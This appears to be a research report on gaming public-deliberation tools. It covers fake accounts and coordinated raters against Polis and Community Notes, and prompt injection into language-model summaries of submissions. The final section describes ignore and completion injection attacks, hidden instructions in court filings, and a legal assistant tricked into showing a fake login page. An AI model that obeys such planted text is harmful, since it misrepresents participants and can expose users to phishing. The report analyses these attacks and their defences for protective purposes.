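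Fake accounts trying to block a statement can do more damage if the software treats them as a separate group. Suppose 90 of 100 people in each of two groups support a statement, giving it a score of 0.80, and 30 fake accounts all disagree. If the software absorbs the fake accounts into one of the groups, that group's figure falls to 91/132 and the score to about 0.615. The cut-off was 0.723 in Anthropic's exercise, which ranked statements with a score of this kind. If the software makes the fake accounts a third group, they contribute a factor of 1/32, and the score falls to about 0.025 despite the statement's 180 real supporters.

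Which of these happens depends mostly on how the accounts vote on everything other than their target. If they copy real participants and differ only on the target, they will probably land among those participants. If they vote alike on many statements and unlike any real participant, they form a tight, distant clump, which improves the silhouette score for adding a group. A few accounts may not shift the map's axes, and if the accounts arrive late, the groups already exist and a rule makes their number less likely to change.

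A third possibility is that a sufficiently distant bloc could become its own group and push A and B together into one, because Polis often settles on two groups. In the first example, the merged group would then support the statement by 110 to 90, and 40 approving fakes would form the other group. The score would be 0.54, higher than if the fakes had infiltrated B, because it would no longer reflect the disagreement between A and B. This is a calculated result, and there is no report of it happening.

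The Computational Democracy Project deliberately designed the measure so that one small group, united in opposition, can stop a statement from scoring high even if everyone else supports it. This protects minorities from the majority, but it gives the same protection to anyone who can use coordinated accounts to form such a group. The project also warns in its documentation that scores can vary a lot depending on how the software draws the groups.

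Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, object to relying on a single division into groups. One of their alternatives, pairwise disagreement, scores a statement by taking every pair of people who approve it and adding up the fraction of statements that one of them approves and the other doesn't. Fake accounts couldn't directly lower a statement's score by rejecting it, because only its approvers enter the sum. For the same reason, a genuine minority would lose its veto. Fake accounts could still raise the score by approving the statement and disagreeing with its real supporters about everything else. Blair and colleagues found their measures much more robust than Polis's to missing votes, but this doesn't imply that they are robust to false ones.

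### Burying statements and flooding the queue

Participants don't choose which statement to vote on next. Polis draws one at random, with odds proportional to this priority:

[agree rate × (1 − pass rate) × (1 + extremity) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−votes/5))]²

The rates include the same added 1 and 2 as before. Extremity is how far from the centre of the map someone would sit if their only vote were to agree with that statement. The last factor favours new statements. It starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten.

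The project's *FAQ* says that this system prioritises divisive statements, but the system also strongly favours popular ones. Gelauff calculates that, at equal extremity, a statement with ten agrees is 121 times as likely to be shown as one with ten disagrees. (The agree rates are 11/12 and 1/12, a ratio of 11, and 11 squared is 121.) A handful of accounts could thus keep most participants from seeing a new statement by disagreeing with it early. This takes far fewer votes than changing the score of a statement that already has hundreds.

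That attack would not have worked from March 2025 to July 2026, because a bug made Polis choose statements with equal odds. Polis now uses the weighted formula again.

Flooding a conversation with near-duplicate statements instead exploits Polis's prioritization of new statements. Polis does no language processing, so it treats ten rewordings of one complaint as ten separate ideas and gives each the boost that new statements get. It also records every author as agreeing with their own statement. Voting on the copies takes time that participants would have spent on other statements, and they don't vote much more to compensate. In Gelauff's data, conversations with 10% more statements had only about 2% more votes per participant. If the same held during an attack, doubling the number of statements in a typical conversation would reduce the votes on each one from about 79 to about 45.

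When statements get fewer votes, popular ones score lower, even if nobody changes their mind. A statement with 90 agrees out of 100 votes in both groups scores 0.80, but one with 9 out of 10 in both scores 0.69. This is because the formula adds 1 to each group's agrees and 2 to its votes, which changes the score more when there are few votes. Honest statements submitted after the flood begins lose the most, since earlier statements have already collected their votes. If every statement lost votes equally, the ranking might hardly change.

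Duplicates can also distort the map itself. Polis gives every copy its own column, so twenty versions of one question count twenty times when it calculates the main lines of disagreement. The flooder's topic could then define the groups. Gelauff reports that in initial simulations, accounting for which statements derive from others changed the clustering "quite a bit", though he gives no figures and wasn't simulating an attack.

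The closest published test of such flooding concerns a different deliberation system. In the simulations in *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), a coalition kept submitting items on the same narrow set of themes and endorsing the items that were already most popular. The flood got into the system's ranked lists, but lists drawn uniformly at random did not change. *Rules Before Oracles* recommends counting how many different authors support an idea instead of how many items express it. That would help against one prolific campaigner but do little against sockpuppets, because each counts as another author.

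### Who decides what stays in

On Polis, the main defence against duplicates is a human moderator, usually the organiser. In strict mode, nobody sees a statement until a moderator accepts it. In permissive mode, statements appear at once and moderators can remove them later. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* gives strict mode as the default and advises rejecting duplicates. The University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* also advises rejecting them, except where they add important nuances. Only 95 of the 255 conversations with a known setting in Gelauff's wider collection used strict mode. In the others, a flood of duplicate statements would have reached participants before anybody could remove it.

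Strict mode shifts the work to moderators, who have to read every submission. The project suggests closing submissions once most new ones are repetitive. That makes sense when participants have few new points left to add, but an attacker who floods the queue early with repetitive submissions could lead an organiser to shut out real participants.

A captured moderator account is worse than either. Its holder could reject every statement from one side, and Polis would then blank out the columns for those statements before drawing the map. The holder could also add their own statements in the middle of the conversation, which organisers did for ordinary reasons in 61% of Gelauff's cases. Participants would not find out, because Polis doesn't tell authors whether a moderator rejected their statement. Small and colleagues acknowledge that the platform relies on "benevolent moderators".

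Some evidence suggests that moderators reject most statements for legitimate reasons. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements with others from the same conversations that had similar numbers of votes. The rejected ones had a pass rate about 7 percentage points higher but did not draw significantly more disagreement, as one would expect if moderators mainly remove confusing or off-topic statements. Still, an average over many conversations could easily hide one dishonest moderator. The organiser can make abuse easier to spot by publishing the full export, which includes rejected statements. The export shows the moderator's final decisions but not their timing.

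The Computational Democracy Project's *Extremism* warns moderators not to remove opinions just because they find them extreme. An honest moderator who fears an attack may be tempted to do this, and would then distort the map for the attacker.

### Would anyone notice?

Agora Citizen Network disputes the project's claim that many attacks would be trivial to detect in the data. In *What we think about Polis*, it argues that anyone with several devices, or software that disguises their location, can pose as many people, and that this prevents Polis from growing beyond trusted communities that receive specific links. But the FAQ says there is technically no limit to the number of participants, and cites a German conversation with more than 33,000.

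The two sides are partly talking about different things. The German example shows that the software can handle a crowd, but not how many of its members were real. A platform can also find fake accounts afterwards and still be unable to keep them out. Agora is right about entry, and the project says the same on its own page about identity, but neither side offers evidence on whether attacks go unnoticed. Both also have a commercial interest. Agora was planning its own platform with stronger authentication, and the project invites large organisations that worry about gaming to discuss the matter as clients. The project does offer them ways to restrict access, and it supports single-use links that would make it harder for one person to vote twice.

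No published experiment appears to have tested sockpuppets against Polis, but researchers have studied coordinated accounts in other systems. *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* (2023) added controlled accounts to simulated rankings and could make a chosen issue appear the most divisive, although this took more accounts when real opinions were more alike. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (2026) simulated coalitions of up to 250 among 1,000 participants but assumed that every identity was genuine. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) found that coordinated raters can fabricate consensus on Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, but Community Notes scores agreement with a different algorithm from Polis.

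Gelauff excluded two of the 271 conversations he collected because of concerns about the integrity of the votes. He was cleaning a dataset rather than looking for fake votes, so the two exclusions don't show how common fake votes are.

An analyst who did want to hunt could start with the export, which gives the time, voter number, statement and value of every vote. Gelauff's figures for ordinary behaviour suggest what would stand out:

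- Several accounts have nearly identical rows. Matching agrees mean little, since about 82% of statements draw more agreement than disagreement, but matching votes on divisive statements and matching passes are harder to explain.
- Accounts vote too quickly or too evenly. The median first session has 28 votes in 239 seconds, or roughly one every eight or nine seconds. Real people also take about 10% longer when they disagree with the majority, and a simple script would not.
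- Many accounts stop after voting on the same statement. In a conversation with 208 statements and random selection, someone who casts 27 votes has only a 13% chance of meeting any particular one. Using the normal interface, an attacker who wants 40 votes on a target needs about 300 such accounts, or fewer accounts that keep going for unusually long.
- A new group appears soon after a burst of arrivals, and its members agree on almost everything.

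Crude attacks would probably fail several of these checks, which gives the project's claim limited support. A patient attacker could vary the timing of the fake accounts' votes and copy the votes of real participants. This takes more effort, but it also helps the accounts blend into an existing group and promote a statement. An attempt to block a popular statement by creating a separate group of fake accounts should be easier to detect, because those accounts have to vote differently from the existing groups.

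None of these signs proves that an account is fake, because a real campaign can leave the same traces. In the German conversation, which a new political movement set up for its early supporters, 26% of the votes came in the first 24 hours. The export has no device or network data that would help distinguish such a crowd from one person running a script.

The organiser can at least check whether the suspicious accounts matter by calculating the groups and scores with and without them. If the same statements rank highest both times, the dispute over who was real is less urgent. Both calculations have to start from scratch, because Polis's published map depends on earlier states that the export doesn't contain, and Gelauff could not reproduce it from the votes. Comparing the published map with a cleaned version would therefore mix the effect of removing the suspicious accounts with the effect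 of recalculating the map.

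## Does requiring agreement across opposed groups stop coordinated raters?

Requiring agreement across opposed groups stops a campaign whose accounts all visibly belong to one side. It works much less well against accounts that pass as members of the other side, and it makes content easier to block than to promote. Most of the evidence comes from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), which publishes its code and ratings.

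On X's Community Notes, volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta has adopted the same core method.

### How the model discounts partisan support

Polis sorts participants into groups and multiplies the groups' support. Community Notes instead gives every rater and every note a position on a single scale. It does this with matrix factorisation, a technique that summarises a huge, mostly empty table of ratings with a few numbers for each row and column. The three ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the model assumes that

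predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software infers the viewpoints from the ratings, without anyone labeling them. It searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings at once, with a penalty that keeps the numbers small, and the resulting scale usually matches political left and right. When a rater and a note lean the same way, the last term is positive, so the model attributes some of the approval to shared politics. A note's helpfulness is the approval that remains after the model accounts for politics and for generous raters.

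X publishes a note only if this helpfulness term reaches 0.40, according to both *Gaming Consensus* and *Auditing the Auditors* (2026). *Auditing the Auditors* adds that a note scoring below −0.05 counts as Not Helpful.

Suppose ten raters with viewpoint −1 all find a note helpful, and ten with viewpoint +1 all find it unhelpful. Take 0.17 for both the overall mean and everyone's leniency, which are roughly the averages in X's data. A helpfulness of 0.16 and a note viewpoint of −0.5 then fit the ratings perfectly:

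- First camp: 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.16 + 0.5 = 1
- Second camp: 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.16 − 0.5 = 0

The note stays hidden. If 90 more people from the first camp arrive and approve it, the same numbers still fit perfectly, and the helpfulness is still 0.16. In this simplified case, helpfulness equals the average of the two camps' approval rates minus 0.34, however many people each camp has. A note therefore needs an average approval of 74%, and a camp acting alone can supply at most 50%. (The penalty lowers the real scores, but a one-sided crowd still gains very little.)

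### Passing as the other side

The model estimates a rater's viewpoint only from that rater's past votes. An attacker can therefore use fake accounts to rate existing notes as members of the opposing camp would, then use the same accounts to approve the target.

Suppose ten accounts with a false viewpoint of +1 rate the example note helpful. Approval in the second camp rises from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 20, the average across the camps rises to 75%, and the note's helpfulness reaches 0.41. X would publish the note, although no real member of the second camp has changed their mind. With the penalty included, the attacker would need more than ten accounts.

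*Gaming Consensus* tested this strategy on a copy of X's data up to January 2025, not on the live platform. The data included about 127 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but also have a stake in its reputation.

X releases ratings only after 48 hours, so an attacker has to guess where a new note will sit on the scale. The team trained a small model to predict this position from the note's text alone. The team then added 100 simulated accounts, each of which rated 100 random notes as a person with an assigned viewpoint would. The assigned viewpoints ran from −0.5 to 0.5, and the accounts ended up spread between −0.4 and 0.4.

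Next, the team took notes less than two weeks old and added one rating at a time, choosing the most effective rating each time, until the note's score passed 0.40. Fewer than ten extra ratings were enough for 10.7% of notes scoring below the median of 0.24. This is the study's headline figure, but it assumes that attackers can take any viewpoint from −1 to 1. With the range that the simulated accounts reached, the figure is 7.0%. It drops to 0.5% for notes in the lowest quarter and to zero for notes below the Not Helpful line.

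The study estimates that manipulating one note costs $30.50, with $30 for ten phone numbers for a month and 50 cents for ten votes. This seems too low because it leaves out the work of building the false viewpoints. At the study's rate of five cents per vote, 100 ratings from each of ten accounts would add $50. The accounts must also be six months old before they can rate. Most organised campaigns could still afford this, and they could reuse the accounts on other notes.

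The model also has a flaw that can let a rater with an extreme viewpoint raise a note's score by objecting to it, even if that viewpoint is genuine. Suppose all of a note's raters sit close together at −0.5 and approve it, and then a rater at −1 marks it Not Helpful. The model fits a trend in which approval rises from −1 toward the middle of the scale, so it estimates that people in the middle like the note even more. X also requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side of the scale, which should prevent a note from passing on extrapolation alone, but accounts with false viewpoints easily meet this requirement by posing as both sides.

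### Why blocking is easier

An attacker needs approval from both camps to get a note published, but only has to lower approval in one camp, which can be their own, to keep it hidden. Suppose nine out of ten raters in the first camp and eight out of ten in the second find a note helpful, which gives it a score of 0.51. If four more people from the second camp rate it unhelpful, approval there falls from 80% to 57%, and the score drops just below 0.40. Those four don't need to fake a rating history, because they can use accounts they have had for years and rate every other note according to their real partisan views.

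The number of votes needed to promote or suppress a note depends on its starting score, and a note at 0.39 is easy to promote. *Gaming Consensus* found that a handful of votes could pull many published notes below the threshold, but it does not directly compare this with promoting notes. X makes some published notes slightly harder to remove by keeping them up until they fall below 0.39, but it raises a note's threshold to 0.50 if enough raters attach complaints such as missing sources.

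Most notes never reach the threshold. In the same data, X was displaying 7.9% of notes, and 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings or more agreement. Someone who wants to hide a note only has to keep it among that majority. A fraudulently promoted note also attracts new raters once it is public, and they may vote it down again, whereas a hidden note doesn't get that extra attention.

Ordinary partisanship can block consensus just as an attack can. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a false rumour spread that one candidate had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* reports that volunteers and AI programs wrote more than 50 notes correcting it, and that none reached consensus despite having plenty of ratings. The article describes party-line disagreement and doesn't claim that anyone coordinated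 the ratings. An organiser who sees a popular statement fail in one camp therefore can't conclude that somebody attacked it.

### How many bad raters does it take?

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested X's open-source algorithm on simulated raters and notes, because with real data nobody knows which notes deserve to pass or which raters are honest. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters roughly as on X. Some raters were "bad", meaning they marked down notes they recognised as helpful enough to publish.

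When bad raters did this to every helpful note, the system published only unhelpful notes once they made up about 12% of all raters. When they targeted only notes with one political leaning, they had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all the helpful notes with that leaning. The share of targeted notes published fell from around 20% to around 1%, while other notes were almost unaffected.

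The 20% figure applies when honest raters are not polarised and rate notes from both sides equally often. When honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, bad raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes while making up as little as 5% of all raters, depending on the combination of these conditions. Coordinated raters are therefore most effective in a divided population, where an organiser has the most reason to use bridging.

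These percentages are compatible with the ten or so accounts in *Gaming Consensus* because the two studies measure different attacks. Truong's bad raters suppress a whole category of notes across the platform, which would take more than 57,000 accounts at 5% of the 1.15 million raters in X's data. The attacker in *Gaming Consensus* chooses one note and needs only enough votes to move it.

The simulation also assumes that bad raters can identify helpful notes by their true quality, which real people can only guess at. Honest raters fit the model exactly, which should favour the algorithm, yet it left 30–40% of helpful notes unpublished even with no bad raters. The simulated attackers only marked notes down, so the results don't show how many attackers it would take to promote bad notes.

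### Coordinated rating in practice

In the best-documented real case, the news site Indicator found that five accounts had worked together on Community Notes during the 2024 British election to protect 84 tweets by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and others tied to the Conservative Party. The accounts marked down 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets. They also posted "No Note Needed" notes, which tell raters that a tweet isn't misleading, and sometimes used identical wording. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

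An unusually high share of the targeted notes lost their Helpful status. Indicator takes this as a sign that a small group can be fairly effective, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence of coordination, because notes about a prime minister during an election attract many genuine opponents, and some would have lost their status without the five accounts. Some attempts failed, and some of the group's objections were correct. Nobody has established who ran the accounts, and neither the main parties nor X answered Indicator's questions.

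Five votes could still matter on some notes. Notes in the *Gaming Consensus* data have about 69 ratings on average, so five votes would be about 7% of the total. Notes on a prime minister's tweets probably had more ratings.

Others have recruited raters openly. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the operator of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate one note as not helpful. X had displayed the note about three hours after someone proposed it, and it lost its Helpful status after about 24 hours. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least 20 more such appeals from this channel and another. Subscribers who read the note and disliked it were mobilised supporters, not sockpuppets. But bridging treats each rating as a separate judgement, and a large group of real people voting on request can still block a note.

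### Defences and their cost to honest minorities

The most promising defence prevents attackers from choosing which notes to target. X sometimes asks contributors to rate a note, through a notification or a feed of notes that need help. Its new filter recalculates a note's score using only those requested ratings, and withholds the note if the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings. *Gaming Consensus* calculates that if X drew on a random 1% of contributors for each note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, raising the estimated cost of an attack from about $30 to about $3,000. The higher figure comes from the cost model rather than from measuring the filter in use.

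This filter could also block notes that minorities have rated honestly. A note about a small religious community might draw most of its informed ratings from members of that community, few of whom would turn up in a random sample. The two scores would then differ without any manipulation, and X would hold the note back. The filter also only prevents publication, so it doesn't help a note that attackers have suppressed.

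X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and can recalculate scores without them. This should work better the more often an attacker reuses the accounts. But people who share a strong conviction also rate notes alike, and a small, close-knit group is easier to mistake for a coordinated network than a large, loose one. Another check leaves out the most active 0.1% of raters, who may include both reused fake accounts and the most dedicated volunteers. Raising the threshold or requiring more ratings would make attacks harder, but it would also delay or exclude good notes, as *Gaming Consensus* acknowledges.

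Another approach judges raters by their record. Community Notes' *Contributor scores* describes giving more weight to raters who are good at identifying notes that will appeal across viewpoints. In the version that Truong and colleagues simulated, a filter removes anyone whose ratings match the final verdict less than two-thirds of the time. It caught most bad raters when there were few of them, but failed once there were enough to change the verdicts it used to judge everyone. When bad raters coordinated, most of the people it removed were honest. Switching the filter off made little difference to the error rates.

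Such scoring can also put pressure on raters who stay. *Auditing the Auditors* notes that people who rated a note helpful may receive negative feedback if the system later classes it as Not Helpful. A rater from a small minority will be in this position more often than most, and can most easily avoid it by voting the way they expect the majority to vote.

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes a less drastic version that estimates how well each rater responds to quality, separately from their politics, and weights their votes accordingly. In tests on ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy on high-traffic notes. It also reduced the effect of simulated coordinated attacks on the targeted notes. An attacker who can fake a viewpoint might also fake a reputation for good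 judgement, though this would take more careful voting. Honest raters with an unusual idea of quality could lose influence.

Truong and colleagues suggest encouraging people to rate notes from all sides, which would not obviously harm minorities. They also suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes that lean one way. This requires a way to label each note's leaning independently of the model, because the model's own estimates become unreliable during an attack.

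### Smaller groups and shorter histories

The percentages from X depend on its model, threshold and volume of ratings, so they do not carry over directly to a deliberation platform. The false-viewpoint strategy would still work there, because any system that infers people's viewpoints from their votes will assign a false viewpoint to someone who votes consistently enough with it.

Coordinated raters need fewer accounts to manipulate a small process. Anthropic's constitution exercise had about 1,000 participants and at most about 139 votes per statement, so ten accounts could have supplied 7% of the votes on one statement. Nobody has tested whether the simulated range of 5–20% applies there, but if it did, it would amount to 50 to 200 accounts instead of tens of thousands.

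Short voting histories also help attackers. The simulated accounts on X cast 100 ratings to establish their viewpoints, and real accounts would have to wait six months before they could rate. On Polis, an ordinary first session has only 28 votes, so an account with few votes doesn't stand out, and the organiser has few earlier votes to check for accounts that vote alike. On X, later raters can correct a false result, but a consultation has no later raters once it closes.

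Judging participants by their record would be even worse in a deliberation about values. A factual note can be right or wrong whatever the raters think of it, but a question such as what an AI should do about religion has no correct answer to score people against. Removing those who often disagree with the result would therefore remove the minority.

Having few participants also limits how much detail the software can capture about disagreement. Community Notes used a single viewpoint scale partly to avoid fitting noise while it had few contributors, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). An organiser using the same model with a thousand participants would have the same reason to use one scale. But a statement can win support at both ends of that scale while harming people who object for unrelated reasons. If the scale separated drivers from cyclists, both groups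 might agree to remove disabled parking bays, and the score would show broad consensus.

Polis has one advantage over X in that an attacker can't send every account straight to the target statement. Organisers can also borrow the idea behind X's new filter by inviting a random panel as well as publishing an open link, then comparing the two groups' results. A statement that does well only among people who came through the link deserves a closer look, though those people may simply care more about it.

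## Can instructions planted in a submission change the summary?

Planting instructions in a submission, known as prompt injection, can change the summary, at least when a small language model writes it. Shifting an opinion map or a bridging score takes many coordinated raters, but in experiments a single planted instruction has often changed what the model reports as the group's view. The published success rates probably overstate the effect of the planted words alone, and no successful case in a real public consultation is publicly known.

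### Why a model can follow the wrong person

When an organiser asks a language model for a summary, the software joins the organiser's instructions, the question put to participants and the submissions into one long text, which the model then continues. Developers train models to follow instructions, and an instruction inside a submission can look much like the organiser's own. Labels such as "Participant 3" show a human reader who is speaking, but the model processes them as more text, and any participant can type them too.

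Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of prompt injection attack in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*. An "ignore" attack tells the model to drop its task and do something else. A "completion" attack supplies a fake answer, so that the original task seems to be over, and then gives the model a new task. Either kind can promote one view, erase other people's views or divert the summary to an unrelated topic. Some attacks use strings that look like computer code and mean nothing to a human reader, but the researchers tested only attacks in ordinary language.

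Organisers can use passwords and access rules to protect the summarising model's settings, but not its input, because people take part by submitting text.

### Attempts in journals and courts

Some academics have hidden text in their papers to influence any language model that helps review them, according to a 2025 report in *Nature* cited by Gudiño and colleagues. Courts have since seen similar attempts.

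In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, filed a motion in a Connecticut court. It contained instructions for any AI model to side with him, written in tiny white text on a white background (Koebler, 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*). A court worker noticed that the spacing looked odd, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*. The judge warned Elliott, who then hid more messages in later filings. On 6 August the judge took away his right to file electronically.

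The instruction had no effect. Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review or decide filings, and the judge denied the motion after reading a printed copy, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. The judge did, however, acknowledge using AI-assisted tools to prepare his decision, according to National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It*.

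Elliott called the hidden text an "audit" of whether the court used AI. The judge punished the attempt anyway, comparing it to a private message to the court that the other side can't see or answer. The comparison also fits consultations, where participants can't reply to an argument that only the software can read.

The trick might not have worked on a current commercial model. The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ* reports that the news site 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott and, when asked about hidden instructions, said it had noticed and ignored them. This was one informal test, and a model's account of its own behaviour after a leading question is weak evidence. The ruling is better evidence, but ChatGPT might have rejected the motion on its merits.

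Two months earlier, in a Brazilian labour court that did use AI, two lawyers hid an instruction asking the model to go easy on their filing. The court's system, Galileu, flagged the passage before the language model processed it, and the court fined the lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about US$16,000, according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*. The same article describes a December 2025 test with no such screening, in which researchers at the security company PromptArmor hid text in a document and gave it to Vincent, a legal research assistant. Vincent then showed the user a fake login page that would have sent whatever the user typed to an attacker. Vincent's owner fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

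Hidden text matters mainly where participants can attach files. Polis participants have to see a statement to vote on it, so hundreds of people would see an instruction planted there. A 40-page PDF from a trade association might never get a human reader. Even an organiser who reads every submission by hand can't protect outsiders who use AI to read them. The Connecticut judge pointed out that opposing parties may use AI tools, and journalists and campaign groups may also run a public docket through their own models.

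### One overwritten opinion

Gudiño and colleagues ran the most direct test of planted instructions in a deliberation. The figures here come from their January 2026 revision. They used opinions from a 2023 British experiment in which Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine wrote consensus statements, texts meant to express what a group can agree on. The 1,034 participants had discussed, in groups of about five, questions such as whether to introduce a universal basic income.

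The team kept the 301 questions that began with "Should", because people can answer these with yes, no or not sure, and set aside 62 for testing. It asked a small language model to write a consensus statement from a group's real opinions, then replaced one opinion with an attack and asked for a new statement. A separate classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. The attack success rate is the share of pairs of statements in which the label changed.

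The attacks came in five styles: direct commands, claims that agreement is impossible, emotional appeals, invented expert endorsements and invented statistics. The team wrote eight versions of each style and tested four of them. Each tested version used either the ignore or the completion method and argued either for or against the proposal, which made up to 80 attacks for each set of opinions.

Three models wrote the statements: Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, and Apertus 8B, which Swiss universities developed. Even without attacks, their statements often failed to match the majority of the group. LLaMA's failed 62.3% of the time, compared with 32.3% for the Habermas Machine. The team therefore kept only the 35,521 pairs in which the original statement matched the majority.

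Attacks on LLaMA succeeded roughly 26–39% of the time in most policy areas. The style of attack mattered more than the topic. Across the three models, attacks that gave commands or claimed that agreement was impossible succeeded 35–52% of the time, while those that used emotional appeals or invented statistics succeeded 25–32% of the time. The emotional appeals also included instructions about what the statement should conclude, so the results don't show how well such appeals work on their own.

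The team also used party manifestos to identify who would benefit from each change. Attacks on LLaMA that moved the result towards the positions of conservative and unionist parties succeeded between 41% and nearly 80% of the time, compared with generally less than 27% for other parties. The other two models showed a similar gap. The parties took no part in the deliberation, so the gap does not mean that conservative participants were easier to manipulate. The manifestos also did not address many of the questions, so each party's rate is based on a different set of questions. The gap is large enough to worry an organiser, but its cause is unknown.

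Most consultations have far more than five participants. In a second test, the team used 26,502 comments by Swiss parliamentary candidates to build groups of 5 to 40 people from the same party. Attack success stayed above zero even with more than 30 contributors. A rate above zero is easy to reach, though, because any change of label counts as a success and models sometimes change their answers for trivial reasons.

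### How much of the change did the attack cause?

Overwriting an opinion adds an instruction but also removes somebody's view. Suppose three people support a proposal and two oppose it. If the attack replaces a supporter's opinion, two supporters and two opponents remain. A model that ignored the attack and reported the tie would change its label from "agree" to "ambiguous", and the study would count the attack as successful. If the team chose which opinion to overwrite at random, this would happen in three out of five such cases.

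An attacker on an open platform can usually add a submission without removing anyone else's, so a fairer test would keep all five opinions and add the attack as a sixth. Replacing the same opinion with a harmless sentence would also help, because it would show how often the label changes without an attack. The filter makes this control more important. The small models matched the majority less than half the time, so some of the matches the team kept were probably luck, and almost any change to the input could turn them into mismatches.

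The attack success rate also counts changes the attacker did not intend. An attack meant to produce agreement, for example, counts as a success if the model instead produces an ambiguous statement. This measure suits an organiser who wants a reliable summary, but it overstates how often attackers can get the result they want.

In another respect, the measure is too lenient because it records only whether the statement is for, against or ambiguous. An attack that makes the model omit a minority's reasons without changing the overall direction counts as a failure, even though erasing opinions is one of the aims the study lists.

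Gudiño's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, includes an updated version of the study with seven models that helps separate these effects. Under attacks arguing for a proposal, 58% of statements that had originally disagreed with it changed to agreement. Losing one opinion can't alone explain this, because removing one person from a majority can at most produce a tie. The planted text, or the model's instability when its input changes, must also have contributed.

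Attacks arguing against a proposal were less effective, turning 35.3% of agreeing statements into disagreement. The models may be biased towards agreement. If so, a rule's supporters could attack the process more easily when the question is whether to keep the rule, and its opponents when the question is whether to abolish it. An organiser could have the model summarise the responses under both wordings and compare the results, though nobody seems to have tested this.

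Evenly divided groups were the most vulnerable. Attacks arguing for a proposal turned 79.2% of originally ambiguous statements into agreement, and ambiguous statements were more vulnerable than clear ones in all seven models. This is unsurprising, because a model has no clear majority to report when opinion is balanced. It is a problem for organisers, who often consult the public because opinion is divided.

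All of these models are small enough to run on a single graphics processor or are cheap versions of commercial products. Governments may well use such models, because they are inexpensive and can run on the organiser's own computers. But the results don't show how the largest models would perform, which might recognise planted instructions more reliably and would probably make fewer mistakes when counting opinions.

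### Detecting, restructuring and counting

Gudiño and colleagues tested three defences on LLaMA, adding one at a time.

The first is a detector. A second language model, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, checks each submission separately for violations of the rules for participants. If it flags one, the software replaces the text with a note that the opinion has been deleted. The detector flagged 99.31% of the attacks and none of the genuine opinions. A general safety model and a grammar program that searched for commands both did worse.

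The second defence reduces every remaining opinion to a stance and a short list of reasons. A classifier labels the stance "agree", "disagree" or "ambiguous" and can output nothing else, so a planted instruction can cause a wrong label but can't add any text. Another language model lists the reasons, and the summarising model receives only the stance and the reasons. The model that lists the reasons still has to read the original text, so a planted instruction could survive in its output.

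The third is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Here the model had to list each participant's stance, count the stances, and then write a statement that followed the majority. It wrote six answers to each training prompt. An answer earned a point for using the right format, another for matching the majority, and up to about one more for its meaning:

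similarity score = 2 × (similarity to the statement written without an attack − similarity to an average statement)

Subtracting the second term stops the model from earning points with a bland text that resembles every consensus statement a little.

The January version and the thesis give very different impressions of how well this works.

| Defences in use | Attack success in Gudiño and colleagues, clear outcomes only | Misalignment in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, all outcomes |
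|---|---|---|
| None | not comparable | 57.9% |
| Detector | not comparable | 47.7% |
| Detector and reduced opinions | 1.8–11.8% | 41.6% |
| All three | 0–1.9% | 20.2% |

The near-zero figures exclude every pair in which either statement was ambiguous. The team excluded these pairs because small changes easily tip uncertain cases, whether or not the changes come from an attack. But this also removes the most vulnerable cases, including those where an attack succeeded in turning agreement into deadlock, which is the aim of claiming that agreement is impossible. The 0–1.9% is therefore the risk that an attack turns a clear yes into a clear no, or the reverse. The risk that an attack spoils the statement in some way is much higher.

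The thesis includes the ambiguous cases. It also recalculates each majority without the overwritten participant, which removes the problem of the missing opinion. Even with all three defences, one in five statements were wrong. For example, 27–29% of statements that should have expressed disagreement became ambiguous.

The detector in the thesis deleted more than 99% of the attacks, yet misalignment fell by only about ten percentage points. If the planted words had caused most of the errors, deleting them should have prevented most of the errors. The most likely explanation is that LLaMA is bad at working out the majority even from honest opinions, as its 62.3% error rate without attacks suggests. The deletion notes may also have confused it. Reinforcement learning then produced the largest improvement, from 41.6% to 20.2%, by teaching the model to count. Much of the apparent protection against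 attackers therefore comes from making the model better at summarising.

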